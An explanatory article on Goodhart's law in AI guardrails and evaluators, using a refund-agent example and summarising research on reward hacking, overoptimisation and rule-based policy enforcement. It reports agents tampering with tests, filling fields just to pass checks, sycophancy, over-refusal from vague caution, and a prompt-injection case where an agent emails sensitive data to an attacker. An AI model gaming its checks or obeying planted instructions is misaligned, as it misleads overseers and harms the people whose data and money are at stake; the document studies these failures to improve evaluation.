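# Goodhart's Law in AI Guardrails and Evaluators

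## What guardrails and evaluators check

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people aim at it. The idea comes from monetary policy, but it applies to AI because developers use measures to guide their systems. They let an answer through if a filter passes it, release a model if it scores well, and train the next model towards whatever earned a high score.

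A *guardrail* is a check that allows, blocks or changes an AI system's input, output or action while the system runs. An *evaluator* is anything that scores the system's work or decides whether it passes, such as a rule, a test suite, another model or a person. Both rely on a condition that a computer or a reviewer can observe, such as a field containing text, a test passing or a score of 9 out of 10. This condition is a *proxy* for the *intended behaviour*, meaning what the people who set up the check wanted the system to do, because neither a guardrail nor an evaluator has direct access to that behaviour.

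Proxies vary widely in complexity. A *rule-based check* is a fixed condition that code tests, such as a pattern match, a threshold or a required field. A *safety classifier* is a model trained to sort text into permitted and forbidden kinds. An *LLM judge* is a large language model (LLM) that developers prompt to score another system's output or decide whether it passes, often against a *rubric*, a written list of criteria. A *monitor* reads a system's actions or written reasoning and flags anything that looks wrong.

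### Where the checks sit

An AI agent is a language model that can call tools, which are software functions for tasks such as looking up a record, sending a message or moving money. Developers can put a check at each point where data enters or leaves the model.

Input guardrails check material before the model processes it. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, counts tool results and stored memory as inputs along with the user's message. These inputs need checking because an attacker can plant instructions in a web page that the agent later reads, an attack called prompt injection.

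A guardrail can check a tool call before it runs and again afterwards. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a guardrail system for single agents and groups of agents, intercepts tool calls and their results as well as user inputs and responses. One of its checks assesses whether the user's intent and the context support an action that would change something. This is closer to assessing the intended behaviour than checking for a required field is, but it still relies on the record of the exchange. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) describes simpler rules that pass a proposed call, block it, or send the agent corrective feedback so that it can try again. If the agent runs out of retries, the system blocks the call permanently and alerts a person.

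Output guardrails check the finished response before it reaches the user. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a defence framework for agents, uses the same language model to classify both inputs and outputs, partly because one model is simpler to deploy and maintain. But a request that the model misclassifies could produce a response that it also misclassifies. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* distinguishes automatic checks from human review, which pauses a run until a person or a policy approves a sensitive action. In OpenAI's toolkit for building agents, output guardrails run only on the last agent in a workflow, so they don't check what earlier agents passed along.

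Developers mostly use evaluators during training and before release. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* sorts them into code-based, model-based and human graders. Code-based graders are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they fail valid answers that don't match the expected pattern. Model-based graders can handle open-ended work, but they cost more, vary from run to run and need calibration against human graders. Human experts often supply the *gold measure*, a more trusted and usually more expensive measure that developers use to test the proxy.

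Anthropic distinguishes the transcript of an agent's run from its outcome. A flight-booking agent's transcript may end with a statement that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Checking the outcome is usually better, and it would catch an agent that only claims success. It catches an agent that booked the wrong flight only if someone has also specified the right one.

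### A refund agent

For example, a shop might run an agent that answers refund requests and can call a tool to issue refunds. Before each payment, a rule-based guardrail checks that the agent has logged an order number, the amount is under $100, and the reason-code field is filled. The owner wants refunds to go only to customers who are owed them, which is not what the guardrail checks.

A customer who has received her $60 headphones writes that they never arrived. The agent logs the order number, selects the code for a lost parcel and proposes a $60 refund. This meets all three of the check's conditions, so the refund goes through. This is a *false pass*, in which the check accepts a case where the intended behaviour is missing.

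The next customer bought a $45 kettle, and a fault at the payment company charged him twice. The shop's system has no order number for the second charge, so the agent leaves that field empty, and the guardrail blocks a refund the shop owes. This is a *false fail*, which means the check rejects a case where the agent did what the owner wanted.

All three conditions are reasonable. The order number makes the payment traceable, the limit caps the loss from any one mistake, and the reason code helps with the accounts. They are also easy to compute because the values are in the payment record, but that record doesn't show whether the parcel arrived.

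Anthropic gives a fuller example of an evaluation for a refund agent, intended to illustrate the available graders. Code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100, sent a confirmation and closed the ticket within ten turns. An LLM judge applies a rubric covering empathy, clear explanation and whether the response was based on the refund policy the agent looked up. The last item comes closest to checking whether the customer is owed a refund, but an agent could still apply the policy correctly to a false story about headphones.

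The shop can use its three conditions to *block* payments, as above, with each verdict deciding one payment. It can also use them to *score* two versions of the agent, by running both on 500 old requests and keeping the one that satisfies the conditions more often. Or it can use them to *train* the model, by rewarding every request that passes and adjusting the model so that passes become more frequent. When the shop blocks, a mistake in the conditions lets through one bad payment at a time. When it scores, the same mistake can change which version it keeps, and when it trains, the model may learn to make the bad payments that the mistake allows.

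### Goodhart's law and its variants

Goodhart's *Problems of monetary management* (1975) is about British monetary policy. Central banks that wanted to control inflation had begun to target a measure of the money supply, and each tended to pick the one that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a later account on a central banking blog, Charles Goodhart recalls that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had chosen. He remarked at a conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it to control something. He meant it as a throwaway line and had not expected anyone to use it seriously.

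The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. She was restating a formulation of Keith Hoskin's in *'Improving ratings'*, her 1997 paper on audit in British universities.

Both versions describe a pattern without explaining its mechanism. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sets out to separate the mechanisms. It defines a Goodhart effect as a case where optimisation makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. Its basic set-up resembles a guardrail. Every possible state *s* has a value *G(s)* on the true goal, which the regulator cannot act on, and a value *M(s)* on the metric, which the regulator can. The regulator picks a threshold *c* and permits only the states where *M(s)* ≥ *c*. At the refund shop, *M* counts how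 many of the three conditions hold, *c* is 3, and *G* is high when the customer is owed the money.

In the mildest variant, *regressional*, the metric equals the goal plus random noise, so selecting for a high metric also selects for favorable noise. Suppose a developer samples 100 answers to a question and keeps the one an LLM judge scores highest. If true quality and the judge's error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an answer that scores 3 points above average has an expected quality only 1.5 points above average. The chosen answer is still probably better than a random one, but its score overstates the gain. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this variant as unavoidable with any inexact metric.

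*Extremal* failures happen when selection pushes a system into a range where the old relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. One example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its design tolerance. An LLM judge can fail similarly. A team might validate a judge on half-page answers, among which the longer ones really are more thorough, and then tune its system for high scores until the answers run to ten pages. The extra length may now be padding, and nobody has tested the judge on answers that long. The judge may fail because it relies on a simplified model of quality that was accurate enough for ordinary answers, or because the relationship between length and quality really changes.

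In the *causal* variant, the people in charge change the metric, or something connected to it, in a way that breaks the metric's link to the goal. Suppose the refund shop used to employ human clerks, and its records show that payments with a reason code were justified more often than payments without one. This was because clerks who filled in the code had usually looked into the case. The owner now has the software fill in a default code, so every new record has one, and the code no longer indicates whether anybody looked into the case.

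The *adversarial* variant involves someone with other goals. A customer who learns that the lost-parcel story always works will tell it again, and attackers can reword a forbidden request until a safety classifier lets it through. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish such cases from the *cobra effect*, in which the regulator causes the problem by rewarding an agent according to the metric. The name comes from a possibly apocryphal bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. Training an AI system on a check has the same structure, because it rewards whatever passes, including ways of passing that the designers didn't consider.

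### Measurement error and proxy failure

Checks also produce errors that have nothing to do with Goodhart's Law. Anthropic describes an audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, that found a task asking for a script without specifying where to save it. The tests look in only one place, so an agent that saves the script elsewhere fails despite following the instructions. In another case, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, "failed" a flight-booking problem by finding a loophole in the airline's policy that got the user a better result. These are ordinary measurement errors, which an evaluator would make on its first run, before anyone optimises against it.

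A *proxy failure*, by contrast, is a gap that selection produces or enlarges. Suppose the refund shop pays an auditor to investigate 100 payments that passed the guardrail in its first month, and she finds 4 that were not owed. The shop then spends half a year adjusting the agent to pass more often, and a second audit of 100 passed payments finds 20 that were not owed. The original 4 in 100 are measurement error, and the rise to 20 is a proxy failure if the adjusting caused it. The shop could not have learned this from the pass rate alone. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on the evaluation and safety of language models, states that identifying such a divergence requires an independent measure of the target. An auditor who only re-read the three fields would almost always agree with the guardrail, so her agreement would not be evidence that the payments were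 owed. An inconsistent auditor can also make a sound proxy look broken.

Proxy failures often start with measurement errors. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes an engineer at Anthropic who found what looked like a large improvement in a newer model. He read the transcripts and noticed that the model routinely limited the number of rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the test software. Once he fixed the defect, much of the improvement disappeared. As far as the account shows, nobody had trained the model to exploit the defect, but a team that chose its next model on that score would have been selecting partly for a habit of limiting queries.

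### Where the pressure comes from

*Optimisation pressure* is any process that favours outputs scoring well on the proxy. The obvious source is training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs and shifts towards those that are rewarded. If the reward comes from a flawed check, the model may learn *reward hacking*, which means scoring well by exploiting a gap between the proxy and the intended behaviour. For example, a coding agent might tamper with the tests it is supposed to pass. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited such gaps in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a related model with further reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. They call the comparison suggestive, which seems right because it covers only one model family under one protocol.

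Pressure can also arise within a single task, without any change to the model. A guardrail that returns corrective feedback shows the agent what was missing and lets it try again. When the refund agent learns that the reason code is empty, the easiest fix is to enter any code, whether or not it is the true one. The retries that *GuardianAgentBench* allows help the agent correct honest mistakes, such as a mistyped order number, but they also give it a few chances to find something that merely passes.

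A third route is automatic prompt tuning, in which software rewrites a system's instructions, tests the new version and keeps what scores better. Guardrails can also be tuned this way. *MAS-Guard* tuned its guardrail prompts in a loop where one agent analyses failures, proposes revisions and verifies them on a separate development set. The separate data guards against revisions that fit only the failures the agent has already analysed. But if the loop uses the same development set often enough, that set also becomes a target to some extent.

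Developers also optimise against the checks when they edit a prompt, run the checks, and repeat until they pass. Anthropic recommends evaluations that give a team "a hill to climb", and warns that one-sided evaluations lead to one-sided optimisation. This can happen without anyone cheating. If the shop runs forty versions of the refund agent on the same 500 requests and keeps the best scorer, it has optimised against its three conditions about as surely as if it had trained on them, though perhaps less strongly. Ulurmak and Kurban caution that picking among saved versions of a model is not equivalent to training it on a reward, and that no common unit measures the pressure from both. More pressure doesn't always do harm, since it can improve the target along with the proxy.

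Ulurmak and Kurban group misleading benchmark scores and faulty reward signals under one description, a proxy that diverges from its target, but they don't claim that the failures "share a single settled cause". They treat Manheim and Garrabrant's four variants of Goodhart's Law as "candidate analogues, not diagnoses". The refund shop shows why this caution is needed. Its second audit found sixteen more bad payments in every hundred, which could have several causes. Customers may have learned which story works, or a default reason code may have made the field meaningless. The shop may also have begun selling something that attracts more false claims, in which case optimisation had little to do with the increase, or the auditor may have become stricter. Ulurmak and Kurban reserve causal language for studies that change the optimisation pressure, hold everything else as constant as they can,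 and measure what happens to both the proxy and the target.

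## Why unchecked qualities get worse under optimisation

The agent may have become better at completing records partly by doing less to find out whether the parcel arrived, which could explain the rise in bad refunds at the shop's second audit. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled such shifts in effort by describing an agent who does several tasks for someone else, some harder to measure than others. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, summarise the core result, which is that agents move effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. If the shop pays a human clerk for each complete refund form, she will spend more time on forms and less on the phone to the courier, perhaps without intending to cheat.

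### A fixed budget of effort

Wang and Huang apply the model to AI systems. An agent's work has *N* qualities, and the evaluator checks *K* of them, where *K* is smaller than *N*. The agent has a fixed budget of effort, which for a language model is computation, and divides it among the qualities. More effort on a quality always improves it, but each extra unit improves it by less than the one before. The designer gives each quality a true weight *w*, and the value of the work is the weighted sum of its qualities.

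If the agent shared the designer's aims exactly, it would divide its effort so as to maximise that sum. Wang and Huang assume that it instead behaves as if it were maximising a sum with different weights:

- for a checked quality, λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w*
- for an unchecked quality, (1 − λ)*w*

Here *r* is the weight the evaluator puts on the quality. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the evaluation, rather than the aims the agent has absorbed from its designer, drives the agent's behaviour. Wang and Huang claim only that the agent's behaviour fits the formula, not that the agent computes it. They suggest estimating λ by comparing the agent's behaviour with and without evaluation.

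The agent gives every unchecked quality no more effort than the designer would want, and usually less. The proof starts by dividing each of the agent's weights by the true weight. The ratio is 1 − λ for an unchecked quality and 1 − λ plus something positive for a checked one, so the unchecked qualities have the lowest ratio. If the agent gave an unchecked quality more effort than the designer's plan does, the last unit of effort there would add less true value than under that plan, because returns diminish. At the agent's optimum, the last unit must add the same value by the agent's weights wherever it is spent, or the agent could gain by moving it. Since no other quality has a lower ratio, the last unit spent on any of them would also add less true value than under the designer's plan, so they too would get more effort. The total would then exceed the budget, which is impossible.

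Since the designer's plan is the single best one, the agent's different plan is worth less. This is true even if *r* equals *w* for every checked quality, so an evaluator that gives the right weight to everything it checks still causes a loss by leaving other qualities out.

### The refund agent's hundred units

Suppose the owner cares equally about two qualities of the refund agent's work, so each has a true weight of 1. The guardrail checks how complete the record is, but nothing checks how well the agent has established that the shop owes the money. The agent has 100 units of effort to divide between the two, and each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it.

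The owner would want a 50/50 split. Each quality is then √50, or 7.07, and the total is 14.14.

Now let λ be 0.8 and *r* be 1. The agent's weight on the record is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 1, and its weight on establishing the debt is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. With square-root returns, the best split is in proportion to the squares of the weights, here 1 to 0.04, so the agent spends about 96 units on the record and 4 on establishing the debt. The record's quality rises from 7.07 to 9.81, and the other quality falls from 7.07 to 1.96. The total value falls from 14.14 to 11.77, a loss of about 17%, but someone who looked only at the checked quality would see a 39% improvement.

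How much the owner loses depends heavily on λ:

| λ | Effort, checked / unchecked | Checked quality | Unchecked quality | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 / 50 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 0.2 | 61 / 39 | 7.81 | 6.25 | 14.06 |
| 0.5 | 80 / 20 | 8.94 | 4.47 | 13.42 |
| 0.8 | 96 / 4 | 9.81 | 1.96 | 11.77 |
| 1 | 100 / 0 | 10.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |

The theorem guarantees a loss for any λ above zero, but the loss can be too small to notice. At λ = 0.2 it is under 1%, because a split a few units away from even is almost as good as an even one. Most of the loss occurs when the evaluation dominates.

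Wang and Huang call the ratio of the agent's weight on a quality to its true weight a *distortion index*, and propose computing it for each quality before deployment. This is easier with reward models (models trained to score outputs) than with human employees, because a developer can calculate how the score responds to each quality. Wang and Huang use the index to explain sycophancy. If human raters struggle to tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from a pleasing wrong one, the reward model will overweight user satisfaction, and the trained system will put too much effort into it.

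The ranking seems useful, but the proposed cut-off isn't right. Under it, a quality gets too much effort if and only if its index is above 1. The checked quality at the refund shop has an index of exactly 1, yet the effort spent on it nearly doubles. Whether a quality gets too much effort depends on how its index compares with the others', and here the other index is 0.2.

The 17% is a loss relative to what the same effort could have achieved, so a more capable agent isn't necessarily worse for the owner. With λ still at 0.8, the total would return to 14.14 once the agent's effort reached about 144 units, but the unchecked quality would return to 7.07 only at 1,300 units. An owner who replaces the agent with a stronger one could therefore be better off overall, even if the new agent investigates claims less carefully than the old one did.

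### More tools and thinner coverage

An agent with more tools can make more kinds of mistake, including mistakes that involve two tools at once. The refund agent might look up the right tracking record and then issue the payment against a different order. Wang and Huang assume that each tool adds at least one quality, and that a fixed fraction of tool pairs each add another. If every tool and every pair adds one, 5 tools give 15 qualities, 20 tools give 210, and 100 tools give 5,050. A shop that runs three checks per tool could cover all the qualities with 5 tools, but only 29% with 20 tools and 6% with 100.

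Coverage shrinks towards zero only if spending on evaluation grows more slowly than the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang regard this as the normal case, because connecting each new tool costs about the same, while testing it against every existing tool costs more each time. This is plausible, but it assumes that each interaction needs its own check. A single check that the right customer received the right amount would catch errors from many pairs of tools.

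Wang and Huang anticipate a version of this objection, in which one model scores the agent's whole run. They reply that a single score gives the agent only one direction in which to improve, however complex the model that produces it. But one direction is enough if the score equals the designer's weighted sum, because an agent that maximised it would do exactly what the designer wanted. The difficulty is getting a score that responds to each quality about as strongly as it should, and counting the evaluator's outputs doesn't show whether it does.

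Their main theorem does not imply that distortion grows as coverage shrinks, although they claim it does. With no checks, every quality has the weight (1 − λ)*w*, so the proportions are the designer's own and there is no distortion. For a large number of equally important qualities, with λ = 0.8 and *r* = 1 as before, checking half of them reduces the value by 17%, checking one in six reduces it by 25%, and checking one in a hundred reduces it by only 7%.

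The claim does hold if we also assume that the evaluator splits a fixed total reward among the qualities it checks, so that each one carries more reward when fewer are checked. The loss is then 22% when half the qualities are checked and 62% when one in ten is. This assumption may well be more realistic for trained agents, but that needs to be tested. For future work, Wang and Huang propose a suitable experiment, which is to give the same base model larger and larger sets of tools and measure the qualities that nobody evaluates.

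### Selection and the size of the errors

True quality can also fall short with no shift of effort at all, if a developer selects among finished outputs by their scores. This is the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. If the true value and the error are independent and normally distributed, and the error averages zero, then for an output with score *s*,

expected true value = mean + (*s* − mean) × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error)).

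The fraction is one half when the error and the true value have equal variances, as in the earlier example of the 100 sampled answers, and one fifth when the error has four times the variance of the true value. In either case, stronger selection still raises the expected true value, so a measured fall in true value needs another explanation.

One possible explanation is that the score's error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls off more slowly than any exponential function. Normally distributed errors are *light-tailed*. If the error is light-tailed, a very high score probably means that the true value and the error are both fairly high, but if the error is much heavier-tailed than the true value, the score is most likely the result of an enormous error on an ordinary output.

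For example, suppose an LLM judge scores answers with normally distributed errors as large as the real differences in quality, except that once in a thousand answers a fault adds an arbitrary amount between 0 and 1,000 points. A developer who samples 100 answers and keeps the top scorer will usually avoid the fault, and can expect an answer about 1.6 standard deviations better than average. A developer who samples 10,000 will almost certainly hit the fault several times. The largest fault then decides the winner, so the chosen answer has a very high score but is only about average in quality.

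*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines what this means for a common safeguard. Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually penalise it for moving away from the original model. They measure this distance with *KL divergence*, which is zero when the two models give every answer with the same probability and grows as the trained model favours answers that the original rarely gave. Staying close to the original might keep the trained model from exploiting the reward model badly.

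Kwa and colleagues prove that when the errors in a reward are heavy-tailed, a model can raise its average reward without limit and end up no more useful than the original model. This can happen even when training penalises divergence from the original. The trained model behaves like the original nearly all the time, but very occasionally gives an answer with an enormous reward. Such answers were not extremely rare to begin with, so making them slightly more common adds little divergence. As the answers become more extreme, the average reward can keep rising while the divergence shrinks towards zero. If the errors are instead light-tailed and independent of true usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes usefulness grow without limit.

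The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow. They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The rewards mostly looked light-tailed, though one test of the larger model on random text was ambiguous. They then searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. Using the best one 1% of the time would have added less than 0.03 to the average reward, and ordinary selection could have added far more for the same divergence. These results are fairly good evidence about those two models, but little evidence about a judge that reads tool outputs or a test suite that an agent can edit, where one exploit might earn full marks.

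*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) summarises later mathematical results by El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) and by Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), which compare the tail of the error with the tail of the goal. If the goal has the heavier tail, optimising the proxy stays useful. As the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's, optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful. In the worst case, the expected value of the goal falls without limit.

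Maier and colleagues argue that the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy omits. That conclusion seems premature, because the proofs cover particular families of distributions, and having many omitted dimensions doesn't establish how heavy the tail is. Their claim that developers can't determine the relevant tail in advance is better supported, since doing so would require a formal description of the goal.

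### Overoptimisation curves

The best-known measurements of a proxy diverging from its target come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used models much smaller than today's. Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on pairs of answers. They then optimised against these models by reinforcement learning and by *best-of-n* sampling, in which the language model writes *n* answers and the reward model picks the one it scores highest.

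They defined *d* as the square root of the KL divergence between the original and the optimised model. For best-of-n the divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so *d* is about 2.4 for 1,000 answers and 3.2 for 60,000. The gain in true reward, starting from zero, followed these curves:

- best-of-n: *d*(α − β*d*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(α − β log *d*)

Roughly, α measures how much optimisation raises true reward early on, and β measures how fast that benefit wears off. The best-of-n curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, while the reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. In an invented example where α is 1 and β is 0.25, best-of-n gains 1 point at its peak, with about 150 answers. It gains 0.75 points with 22,000 answers and nothing with 24 million.

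The reward model's scores kept rising past the peak. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers moving outside the range the reward model was trained on, which is the extremal variant of Goodhart's law. They proposed the best-of-n formula after seeing data for up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000, which is better evidence for the formula than a fit to existing data.

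Larger reward models had smaller values of β, so developers could optimise against them for longer before quality fell. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. In a limited comparison, a 6-billion-parameter language model overoptimised no more than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, and true reward peaked at almost the same distance for both. A penalty on KL divergence had about the same effect as stopping earlier and gave no better true reward at a given distance, although Gao and colleagues warn that this could depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a similar result, so the same *d* doesn't mean the same optimisation pressure under both methods.

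The "true" reward in these experiments came from a reward model with 6 billion parameters, because human labels were too expensive. This model labelled the comparisons used to train the smaller reward models, and it scored the final answers. The curves therefore show how the smaller models' scores diverged from the larger model's. If the larger model also overrated long or flattering answers, exploiting that flaw would have counted as a real gain. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between the labels and what people want is a separate source of overoptimisation that their set-up can't capture.

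Two later papers partly support this picture. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits *direct alignment algorithms*, which train a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. It uses GPT-4's preferences as the gold measure. A simple quadratic curve in *d* fits about as well, so the results support a rise and fall more strongly than they support that exact formula.

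In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove a limit on how much optimisation can gain from *M* preference comparisons when the permitted KL divergence is *K* (above, *K* was the number of checks). The attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log *M* and *K*. Intuitively, *M* comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, so they can at most help find the best of those. If quality is normally distributed, the best of a large group improves only slowly as the group grows. Once *K* passes about log *M*, the comparisons provide no further information to guide optimisation, and optimising more risks exploiting errors in the proxy.

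Aouad and colleagues varied the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest true reward for each amount. Their formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation when the labels had no noise. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the square root of log *M* by only about 40%, so by this formula, adding more data of the same kind helps slowly. For the smallest proxy models, a formula with log *M* instead of its square root fitted about equally well. The gold measure was again a model, this time with 70 billion parameters, and they leave tests with human preferences and full policy training to future work.

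### When a proxy is safe to optimise

None of this shows that optimising a proxy must do harm. The effort model assumes that qualities compete for a shared budget, that effort on one does not improve another, and that λ is given. Changing any of these assumptions can change the result a lot.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) covers the harshest case. A person cares about several attributes of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. The AI system gives no weight to the omitted attributes, which corresponds to λ = 1 in the refund example. The paper proves that if optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the system could reduce it and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

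Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommender. Its designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but rewards only the first two because they are easier to measure. Total value rises at first, then falls as the system takes resources from diversity and well-being. They also give conditions under which total value eventually drops below any level, however low. This happens if the omitted attributes can fall low enough and if, roughly, the world cannot be changed forever in any direction while staying within the available resources and keeping total value above a given level.

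The argument depends heavily on the condition that attributes "can fall low enough". In *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical analysis of the same model, Neth points out that real attributes may have a floor. In his example, a person values the sum of two features and starts with 2 of each. Maximising one drives the other to zero, but the total still rises from 4 to about 4.25. He also objects that the condition excludes any case where there is a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can plainly fail in such cases too.

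Neth proposes two other conditions. Under *Minimal Balance*, at least one feature the proxy omits is above its minimum in the best achievable state. Fully optimising the proxy then misses that state, though it may still be an improvement. Under *Actual Balance*, some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every achievable state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the current one. Fully optimising the proxy then leaves you worse off than doing nothing.

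If the refund shop's agent currently splits 100 units evenly between the two qualities, the total is 14.14. With the unchecked quality driven to zero, the total is at most 10, so Actual Balance holds and full optimisation does harm. If the agent instead currently spends 15 units on each quality and wastes the other 70 on pleasantries, the total is 7.75. Putting all 100 units into the record would then raise the total to 10, though this is still less than the 14.14 the owner could get from an even split of the whole budget.

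A wasteful starting point also lets checked and unchecked qualities rise together. If training puts the 70 idle units to use and λ is 0.5, the agent ends with an 80/20 split. The unchecked quality rises from 3.87 to 4.47, and the checked one more than doubles. This may partly explain why a proxy often works well early on and then stops working, since the trade-offs begin only after the slack is used up.

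Spillovers matter even more. To fill in the reason code correctly, the agent may have to open the courier's tracking record, which also helps to show whether the shop owes the money. Suppose a quarter of the effort spent on the record also counts towards establishing the debt. With λ at 0.8, the agent now puts everything into the record and achieves 15.0 out of a best possible 15.3, so the loss shrinks from 17% to about 2%. If half the effort carries over, the owner's best plan is also to put everything into the record, and the loss disappears.

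Wang and Huang say that such correlations, when imperfect, weaken the distortion but don't remove it. The last example suggests that an imperfect correlation can sometimes be enough, but it has to survive optimisation. If the agent learns that any reason code will pass, it no longer needs to open the tracking record, and the spillover stops.

A proxy can be harmless even without spillover if improving the omitted quality is a poor use of resources. Neth gives a case where a person values one feature twice as much as another, and a unit of either takes the same resources. A proxy that counts only the more valuable feature leads to the best state, because shifting resources to that feature always adds more value than it removes. This is a reasonable defence of a crude check when the designer knows that what it measures matters most. The defence is much weaker for the refund shop, which checks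 its fields mainly because they are easy to compute.

All these conditions concern the end point of optimisation, and most developers stop well before that. Neth's results apply only in the long run and don't show how soon the harm begins. He suggests optimising until things start getting worse, then stopping to look for a better proxy. A developer doing this needs to know only whether true value is rising or falling, but the proxy can't show even that. Gao and colleagues could locate their peaks because they had a gold model to score every answer. The refund shop would need audits more than twice a year to find its own peak.

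## Rule-based guardrails and the facts they cannot see

An audit would find the refund shop's bad payments only after the money was gone. The shop's guardrail runs before each payment, so it could stop a bad one, but only if the facts it checks differ between refunds the shop owes and refunds it doesn't.

### From a tool call to a verdict

A rule-based guardrail tests an event, usually a tool call that the agent has proposed but the system hasn't yet run. Software extracts facts from the call, checks whether they meet a condition, and allows or denies the call. At the refund shop, the event is a proposed payment, and the facts come from its order number, amount and reason code. The software allows the payment if all three of the shop's conditions hold.

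*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary et al., 2026) describes a more elaborate system called FORGE. Its policies are written in Datalog, a database language in which a rule derives a new fact whenever all its conditions hold. One rule denies an action that sends sensitive data outside the organisation and depends on untrusted input. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise a vendor's document, which contains a planted instruction to send internal data to an attacker. The agent reads the document, opens a sensitive internal file and tries to email an outside address.

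The email call alone doesn't show whether the email is acceptable, since agents send legitimate emails with the same tool. FORGE records which earlier events may have influenced each later one. It labels anything that depends on untrusted input as untrusted, and anything that depends on sensitive data as sensitive. The email gets both labels, so FORGE blocks it.

If one rule derives a denial and another a permission, the denial wins. If no rule derives either, a default applies. Datalog treats any fact it can't derive as false, so the wording of a rule determines what happens when data is missing. "Deny the email if the file is marked sensitive" causes a false pass when the file is sensitive but nobody has marked it. "Deny the call unless there is a recorded approval" causes a false fail when somebody approved the call but forgot to record the approval.

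Palumbo and colleagues guarantee correct enforcement only if the facts faithfully describe what happened and the policy expresses what its owner wants. The shop's guardrail does not fully meet the second requirement. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a guardrail for agents that issue refunds and modify orders, separates whether an action is well formed from whether it is permitted. Two of the shop's three conditions only require a field to contain something, so they mostly test whether the request is well formed.

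### When the deciding fact is missing

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies requests that look harmless because the fact that makes them forbidden is stored elsewhere. In one case, a user asks an agent to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. The agent shares the whole folder, which holds a handbook, a set-up guide and a file called Team Reference Sheet. HR had put that last file there temporarily, and it contains pay guidance that only HR and managers may read. The user meant well, and nothing the agent received revealed the restriction.

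Wu and Gong's benchmark has 60 requests that lead to a breach of company policy if the agent carries them out, and 60 similar requests that don't. It covers eight kinds of violation, including messages to people who have left and summaries that mix confidential figures into an email for an outside partner. The tools return ordinary business data without labels such as "confidential". Wu and Gong tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and had people review all 600 transcripts. The models committed a violation in 286 of 300 risky cases, or 95.3%. The models had instructions to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, which probably raised the rate.

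Putting the company's general rules in the prompt cut violations to 122 of 300, or 40.7%. Violation rates ranged from 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for GPT-5.4 nano. The models still had no information about which files or contacts the rules applied to, so the improvement presumably came from caution about requests that sounded sensitive. Such caution can also make a model refuse permitted requests. Violations on permitted requests barely changed, but that count doesn't include needless refusals.

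A fixed rule that reads only what the agent reads has the same difficulty. Wu and Gong tried a simple filter that searched outgoing content for sums of money, small percentages and words such as "salary" and "breach". When it blocked something, it was right 96% of the time, but it caught only 40% of the violations. More patterns would not have helped it detect a departed contact, whose name and address look like anyone else's.

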